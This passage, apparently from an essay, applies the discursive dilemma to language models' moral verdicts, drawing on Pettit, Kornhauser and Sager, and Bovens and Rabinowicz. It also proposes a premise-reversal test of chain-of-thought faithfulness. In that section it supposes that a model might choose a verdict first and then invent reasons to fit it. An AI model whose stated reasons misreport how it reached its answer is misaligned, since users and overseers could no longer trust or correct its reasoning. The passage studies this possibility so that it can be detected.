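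The user supplied the premises in these conversations, so the results don't show whether the models' own reasons affected their verdicts. A model could use the user's premises and still reach its verdict without relying on anything it wrote itself.

### Abstract values and particular cases

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes et al., 2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 which values matter in moral judgment, then asked them to judge concrete violations of those values. Each model was reasonably consistent within each set of questions, but the values it endorsed often conflicted with its judgments of the cases. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?* (Moore et al., 2024) also found that models' answers were fairly stable when questions were paraphrased or translated, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

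The discursive dilemma could explain some of these conflicts without insincerity. If a model gave the majority answer to every question, its verdict would contradict its stated reasons whenever the majority verdict conflicts with the majority reasons, even if every author it had learned from was consistent. Values also don't determine a verdict as premises do, so some of the conflicts may not be real contradictions.

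Models might also fail to follow their premises because they can't work out what the premises imply. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested this with arguments from encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories. Models had to recover the conclusion from the premises and the premises from the conclusion. Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, and scores were about 0.08 higher for recovering premises than for recovering conclusions.

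Much of the difficulty came from the format. Models often listed several conclusions when the scoring allowed only one, or split a conclusion such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two and got no credit. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on that task from 0.51 to 0.66. When Kierans and colleagues removed the source text and left only the premises, the scores barely fell and often rose, which suggests that the models had already learned these well-known arguments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well models derive conclusions in unfamiliar cases. But the promise case takes only one short step of logic, so if a current model affirmed both premises and then cleared the woman, the cause would probably not be a lack of ability.

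### Reversing one premise

A more direct test of whether a model's reasons determine its verdict would reverse one of them and hold everything else fixed. Some existing tests change the question instead. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors that a model's reasoning called decisive, then checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, have a second model read the reasoning and predict the answer to a changed question, and they include moral questions. But if the woman says "I'll try" instead of "sure, I'll be there", a model might change its verdict without using its written reasons at all. The premise-reversal test would leave the story alone:

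1. Have the model state its view of the promise and the excuse, then give a verdict.
2. Reverse one of these views in the text, for instance to "she made no binding promise", and keep the other word for word.
3. Delete the verdict and let the model continue.
4. Repeat the test with a paraphrase in place of the reversal, to see how often the verdict changes anyway.

If the verdict depends on the written premises and the model accepts the linking rule, the results should be as follows.

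| Original reasons | Original verdict | Promise reversed | Excuse reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, no excuse | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Promise, excuse | not wrong | not wrong | wrong |
| No promise, no excuse | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| No promise, excuse | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |

Even a perfectly faithful model should keep its verdict after half of these reversals, so the share of verdicts that change is a poor measure of faithfulness. An ideal model that samples its chains from Profile A, for example, should change its verdict 70% of the time when researchers reverse a random premise. Researchers would instead have to compare each verdict with the one the altered premises imply.

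When majority reasons and the majority verdict conflict, an especially useful test would start with a chain that clears the woman because of her excuse. Editing the chain to say she has no excuse would make it state the majority's view on both premises. If the model then condemns her, it is following its stated reasons against the majority verdict. If it still clears her, something else is determining its answer, perhaps the majority verdict or a general tendency to be lenient.

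The model might also undo the change by writing that she did have an excuse. Researchers should count these cases separately, because the verdict may still depend on the restored premise. Such cases should be less common when many people hold the reversed view. In Profile A, 30% of people reject each premise, so neither reversal would look like an obvious mistake.

A model could pass this test even if it had chosen its reasons to fit a verdict. It might settle on "not wrong", invent an excuse, and then judge that she acted wrongly once someone removed the excuse. Researchers could detect this by asking about the excuse in a conversation that never asks whether she acted wrongly. They should first state in that conversation that she made a binding promise, because in Profile B the ideal model finds no excuse when asked about it alone but finds one after affirming the promise. If a model finds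 an excuse only when it also has to judge her, the verdict is probably influencing the reasons.

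## Which majority should a model follow?

Philosophers and legal scholars who work on the discursive dilemma disagree about which majority a group should follow, and their arguments apply only partly to a language model. In a version of the dilemma that Mongin describes, three judges have reached their decisions separately, and a fourth must make the best of them. The fourth judge can count the others' verdicts, or count their answers on each issue and derive a verdict from those. A model's situation is similar because the people who wrote its training corpus, like the first three judges, never deliberated together.

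### The case for following the reasons

The main argument for following reasons concerns groups that pursue a purpose over a long period. Pettit (2003) points out in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that such groups sooner or later face an issue that their earlier decisions already settle. Those decisions then serve as premises, even though the members often agree on a decision without agreeing on why, and so may seem to have no premises to vote on.

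Suppose three people run a club. They decide, by two votes to one, that "sure, I'll be there" is a binding promise. Later they decide, again by two to one, that forgetting is no excuse for breaking a promise. Only one of them voted for both decisions. A member then says "sure, I'll be there" and forgets to come. The earlier decisions imply that he acted wrongly, but if the three vote directly on his case, they will clear him.

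The club can't act on all three votes, because it would have to both blame him and let him off. According to Porello, an agent can't hold inconsistent beliefs or commitments at the same time, so a group that accepts contradictory majority views can't count as an agent. Pettit argues that groups with purposes must therefore "collectivize reason", which means requiring the group's judgments to be consistent, as well as each member's. He regards groups that do this as subjects in their own right, whose judgments can differ from those of every member.

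Consistency alone doesn't favour the premises, though. The club would be just as consistent if it kept its September verdict and gave up one of its earlier decisions, perhaps by announcing that forgetting is an excuse after all. Pettit acknowledges this option. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) conclude more generally in *The Many as One* that anyone who wants groups to be as coherent as individuals still has to defend a choice about which majority to sacrifice.

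Pettit defends that choice by appealing to justification. As Bovens and Rabinowicz explain his argument in *Democracy and Argument*, voting on the premises, unlike voting on the verdict alone, makes a group's reasons public, so people who dislike the conclusion can challenge them. Moen adds in *Collectivizing Public Reason* that a group with inconsistent judgments fails to give a reason for its decision. If the club clears the forgetful member and someone asks why, any consistent answer must deny something that most of its members accept.

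Chatbot users have a similar interest in reasons. A user who reads that the woman in the promise case had no adequate excuse can reply that she was in hospital, but one who reads only that she acted wrongly doesn't know what to correct. Correcting a reason can change the verdict only if the verdict depends on the stated reasons, though, and in current models it often may not.

### The case for following the verdicts

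Premise-based aggregation can overrule most of a group's members on the question the group has to answer. In an example from Kornhauser and Sager, a community is considering drastic cuts to car emissions. A third of its members expect disastrous warming that no new technology will prevent, a third expect technology to prevent it, and a third don't expect it at all. Majorities accept that disastrous warming is on the way and that technology won't help. A vote on the premises would therefore lead to the cuts, although two thirds of the community are convinced that it will avoid disaster without them. Kornhauser and Sager say this might be acceptable in some circumstances, but consider it unlikely as a general rule for a democracy.

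However, how many people a procedure overrules depends on what we count. If the group in the promise case declares that the woman made a binding promise, had no excuse and acted wrongly, it contradicts four of the nine individual judgments: Cara's on the promise, Ben's on the excuse, and both of theirs on the verdict. Clearing her for either Ben's or Cara's reasons also contradicts four. In Profile A, where 40% of people accept both premises and 30% accept each one alone, condemning her contradicts the fewest judgments. In Profile B, where the shares are 30%, 35% and 35%, clearing her contradicts the fewest. Anyone who thinks that overruling people always counts against following the majority on the premises must therefore give the verdict more weight than the reasons.

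One reason to follow the majority's verdict over its reasons is that people can be surer of a verdict than of any reason for it. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a vote on easing restrictions on abortion. A third of the group opposes the change, a third supports it because the restrictions violate gender equality, and a third supports it because they violate autonomy. A majority rejects each argument, so a vote on the arguments would keep the restrictions. But the supporters may be much more committed to the view that the restrictions are unjust than to their own explanations. Kornhauser and Sager would then treat the shared view as the community's reason for the change.

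This example relies on a view of moral reasoning that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. When a principle conflicts with a firm judgment about a particular case, a person may revise either one. In the promise case, someone might be certain that the woman did nothing wrong and conclude from this that casual assurances aren't binding. On this view, a "premise" can follow from the verdict, so there is no general reason to count the premises first.

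A verdict can also reflect more than the listed premises. A commenter who clears the woman may have noticed that her friend never helps anyone else, without turning this into a principle. Such background knowledge may improve the verdict, but irrelevant preferences may make it worse. Bovens and Rabinowicz give the example of professors who are supposed to judge a colleague on teaching and research but ignore the teaching. Voting on each premise may reduce this problem, but it also lets people vote strategically. Ben, for example, could pretend to think there was no promise in order to get the woman cleared. Writers who exaggerate every reason for their verdict would have much the same effect on training text.

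Kornhauser and Sager also consider how confident people are. Suppose Ann is 60% sure of each premise, and her grounds for the two are unrelated. She should then be only 36% sure that the woman acted wrongly, so in a vote on the verdict she should join Ben and Cara in clearing the woman unanimously. A vote on the premises would still condemn the woman. If Ann were nearly certain of both premises, and Ben and Cara each only just rejected one, following the premises would look more reasonable. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that people's confidence gives no general support to either procedure.

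### Can moral premises be separated?

Pettit's version of the dilemma assumes "independent or separable premises". Without legal doctrine to fix the premises, people can keep dividing a moral question into deeper ones, and where they stop can change the verdict that premise-based aggregation gives.

Suppose everyone agrees that the woman's promise was binding if she meant it as a commitment or if her friend relied on it. Ann thinks the woman meant it as a commitment, Ben thinks her friend relied on it, and Cara thinks neither is true.

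| | She meant it? | He relied on it? | Binding promise? | No adequate excuse? | Acted wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Majority | no | no | yes | yes | no |

If the group votes on whether there was a binding promise, it decides that there was and condemns her. If it votes on the two grounds for a promise, it rejects both, concludes that there was no promise, and clears her, even though nobody has changed their mind. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an abstract example with the same structure and call the premise-based procedure unstable for this reason. A user who tells a model to begin with her intentions could therefore get a different verdict from one who tells it to begin with the promise, even if the model gives the majority's answer to every question. Verdict-based aggregation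 clears her either way.

Some premises may be impossible to separate. If a woman says "sure, I'll be there", a person might take her to mean "I'll be there unless something comes up". If something then does come up and she stays away, she could be said either to have had an excuse for breaking her promise or to have kept it. This person can't decide whether she broke her promise without also deciding whether she had an excuse.

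A defender of the premise-based procedure can reply that correlated answers don't make questions inseparable. In Profile B, most people who accept one premise reject the other, but they understand both questions and can answer them separately. The procedure fails only when the answer to one question changes what the other means. It also helps if people agree on how to divide the question before they know the result, as with the published rules of a competition. Pettit recommends reasoning as a group only where it is possible, so he can accept that some moral questions can't be divided.

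Verdict-based aggregation has a milder form of the same problem, because someone who follows the majority verdict must still decide which question counts as the verdict. "She acted wrongly" is the verdict here, but it becomes a premise if the friend asks whether she owes him an apology.

### Which procedure is right more often?

If moral questions have right answers, we can also ask which procedure finds them more often. Bovens and Rabinowicz think this question makes sense for many group decisions, since people who lose a vote often accept that it was legitimate but still believe the decision was mistaken. They give their full analysis in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006).

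Suppose that each person is right about each premise with probability 0.6, that all errors are independent, and that the four possible states of the premises (both true, only p true, only q true, neither true) are equally likely. With three people, a majority is right about a given premise with this probability:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

When both premises are true, premise-based aggregation gives the right verdict only if the majority is right about each premise, which has a probability of 0.648², or 42%. Verdict-based aggregation is right only if at least two people accept both premises. Each person does so with probability 0.36, so the chance that at least two do is 30%. The table gives the chance of a right verdict in every state.

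| Premises that are true | Premise-based | Verdict-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 42% | 30% |
| Only one | 77% | 85% |
| Neither | 88% | 93% |
| Average over the four states | 71% | 73% |

Verdict-based aggregation is slightly better on average, but only because it clears defendants more readily. The defendant is innocent in three of the four states, so a group that always cleared her without considering the case would be right 75% of the time, more often than three people using either procedure.

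The comparison changes as the group grows.

| Number of people | Premise-based | Verdict-based |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 71% | 73% |
| 11 | 78% | 78% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 75% |

In a very large group, about 60% of people are right about each premise, so the majority on each premise is almost certainly right. But when both premises are true, only about 36% accept both, so the majority verdict clears a guilty person almost every time. Verdict-based aggregation then does no better than clearing everyone. List proves that this happens whenever people's competence on each premise is above one half but below about 71%, the same limit that determines when large groups have conflicts. Above that limit, both procedures approach 100% accuracy.

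According to Bovens and Rabinowicz, verdict-based aggregation tends to do better in small groups, with less competent members, and when the premises are less likely to be true. A language model learns from an enormous number of authors, so on these assumptions accuracy seems to favour premise-based aggregation. The results are reversed when any one of several wrongs is enough for guilt. Verdict-based aggregation then produces guilty verdicts too readily, and in a large group of moderately competent people it gives the wrong verdict when the accused committed none of the wrongs.

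The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. Kornhauser and Sager report a result by Rabinowicz that verdict-based aggregation is at least as good at avoiding false positives, while premise-based aggregation is at least as good at avoiding false negatives. In the three-person example, if the woman made a promise but had a good excuse, the group wrongly condemns her 23% of the time when it aggregates premises and 15% of the time when it aggregates verdicts. Someone who thinks it is worse to blame the innocent than to excuse the guilty has a reason to follow verdicts, at least in a small group.

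### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose the woman did make a binding promise but was in hospital on the day. If a group decides that she made no promise and that being in hospital is no excuse, it is wrong about both premises but still correctly clears her. A group can reach the right verdict through mistakes like this only when that verdict is "not wrong", because condemning her requires accepting both premises.

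If we count only right verdicts that rest on right answers to both premises, the premise-based procedure succeeds 42% of the time with three people, compared with 30% for the verdict-based procedure, which needs a majority of people who are each right about both premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that the premise-based procedure always does better by this standard as long as people's errors on the two premises are at least partly independent.

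Whether right reasons matter depends on what people want from the verdict. The woman's friend may only need the right verdict to decide whether to stay angry. But if he wants to know how to treat the next person who says "sure, I'll be there", a wrong reason could mislead him. Bovens and Rabinowicz also mention the reliabilist view that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable method. On that view, verdict-based aggregation could sometimes give a group more knowledge than premise-based aggregation, even if it involves more mistakes in reaching the verdict.

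### When authors share their mistakes

If the millions of authors in a corpus copy one another's arguments, their errors aren't independent. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that large majorities remain more trustworthy than single voters if opinion leaders don't influence people too much. But if every author copied one of three equally popular writers, the corpus would be no more accurate than three people, and the example would again give 71% and 73%.

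Averaging over the four states gives a simple formula for the premise-based procedure, where m is the chance that the majority is right about a premise:

accuracy = (1 + m²) ÷ 2

The formula assumes that the majority's errors on the two premises are independent. If the authors are also independent of each other, m approaches 1 as their number grows. Suppose instead that the public discussion of each premise has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case 65% of authors are right, and a 20% chance of being misleading, in which case only 40% are. Each author is still right 60% of the time, but as the number of authors grows, m approaches only 80% and the accuracy of the premise-based procedure approaches only 82%. The verdict-based procedure stays at 75%, because the share of authors who accept both premises is always less than half. If m fell below about 71%, the premise-based procedure would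 do worse than the verdict-based one.

Societies have shared moral mistakes, such as accepting slavery, so this limit could be low on some questions. Nobody can measure m for a moral premise without already knowing the right answer.

A person's errors on the two questions can also be related. If people who are right about the promise are usually right about the excuse, more people will accept both true premises. List points out that if each person is either right about both or wrong about both, the verdict-based procedure also approaches 100% accuracy in a large group. The accuracy argument for premises is therefore strongest when people's errors on the two questions are unrelated and few people copy one another.

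### Does the argument from agency apply to a model?

Pettit argues that groups have a reason to be consistent because they keep their judgments and act on them. A single chain of thought may be consistent throughout, but it is less clear that the chains a model writes for different users belong to one agent.

Kornhauser and Sager show why consistency within a single decision isn't enough. They imagine three laws, the first justified only if A is true and B is false, the second only if both are false, and the third only if both are true. A legislature that voted on the reasons each time and passed all three would have both accepted and rejected each claim, so it couldn't use its reasons to justify the laws to anyone who objected. A model can contradict itself in the same way. In Profile C, where the greedy verdict depends on which premise comes first, two users can each read an internally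 consistent chain, one saying that the woman made a binding promise and the other saying that she didn't.

The question matters especially to constructivists about ethics, who hold that moral truths depend on what follows from the standpoint of someone who already values things. If a model had a standpoint of its own, its values might settle the promise case for it, whatever either majority thought.

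The philosopher Sharon Street holds that a judgment about someone's reasons is true if it withstands scrutiny from the rest of that person's values, given the facts. The values must all belong to one person, because only then can they count against one another. Street argues that some connections between a person's values are part of what valuing is. For example, a person might say she has a conclusive reason to catch a train and know that she must leave now to catch it. If she sees no reason at all to leave, she doesn't really think she has a reason to catch the train. Cara's judgments don't have to fit Ann's view of promises in this way. The contradictory majority views in the promise case come from several people rather than from one person who has made a mistake, so on Street's account no moral truth follows from them. Different moral truths may follow from Ann's values and from Ben's.

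Christine Korsgaard argues that a person needs a unified standpoint because she has to act. She may have conflicting impulses but has only one body, so she must settle the conflict in a way she can regard as her own decision. Korsgaard compares a person to a city, whose acts are its own when they result from its constitution. If one faction overpowers the others, the city as a whole hasn't acted. Korsgaard also follows Kant in arguing that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. If that is right, some moral conclusions hold for every agent, whatever the majority believes.

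A consistent chain of thought has the logical connections that both accounts require, but the opinions a novelist gives a character can have them too. Andreas's small network wrote consistent articles by imitating different types of author, and he doubted that such a model has beliefs of its own. When the ideal model samples a chain, it reproduces the standpoint of an actual author. If it instead takes its view of promises from one set of texts and its view of excuses from another, it may produce a standpoint that nobody holds.

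A supporter of machine agency could reply that the opinions of Pettit's groups also come from a crowd. A firm that follows its premises can commit itself to a sacrifice that no worker supports. The commitment still belongs to the firm if the firm acts on it and lets it constrain later decisions. By that standard, it doesn't matter that a model's opinions come from a crowd. The model's consistency would be harder to dismiss as imitation if it affirmed the same premises to different users, acted on them, and withdrew verdicts that conflicted with them.

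Post-training may move models in this direction, but the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed nearly a quarter of their verdicts when the story was retold from another point of view. Street's account also requires that a model value something, and consistency wouldn't show that it does.

Even a model with a unified standpoint would have no special reason to adopt the majority's premises. The argument from agency would require it to be consistent, and clearing the woman because she had an excuse is as consistent as condemning her. It would be another moral judge, like Ann, and would have to decide how much weight to give other people's opinions.

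### Choosing a procedure case by case

Kornhauser and Sager reject a general rule in favour of reasons, but they do not propose one in favour of verdicts. In 1993 they recommended that courts hold a "metavote", in which the judges vote on which procedure to use, and they still thought so in 2004.

The metavote works only if people choose a procedure on its merits. If Ann, Ben and Cara each support whichever procedure gives the verdict they already favour, Ann will vote for the premise-based procedure and the other two for the verdict-based one. The metavote then always gives the same result as verdict-based aggregation. Open discussion beforehand might discourage people from voting this way but can't rule it out.

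The people who wrote a training corpus can't hold a metavote, so developers or users have to choose, and they also have to decide whose majority matters. Kornhauser and Sager describe a similar difficulty in legislatures. Two thirds of the public might support a law on the same grounds, while two thirds of their representatives support it but disagree about the grounds. If the representatives voted on each ground separately, they could defeat the law despite the public's agreement. Likewise, a panel of raters' majority reasons could conflict with its majority verdict even when there is no such conflict among the model's users.

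The choice sometimes seems fairly easy. A user who asks whether most people would blame the woman wants the majority verdict. A user who asks how an agreed set of workplace rules applies to a case wants a verdict that follows from the rules, so premise-based aggregation suits that request better. But a user who asks what to think about a friend's broken promise hasn't chosen either procedure.

Unlike a court, a model doesn't have to give a single ruling. It could tell the user that most people think she made a binding promise and most think she had no adequate excuse, but that most would still clear her because they disagree about which defence succeeds. It would need to know the profile of opinion to do this accurately, and nobody has collected one for most moral questions.
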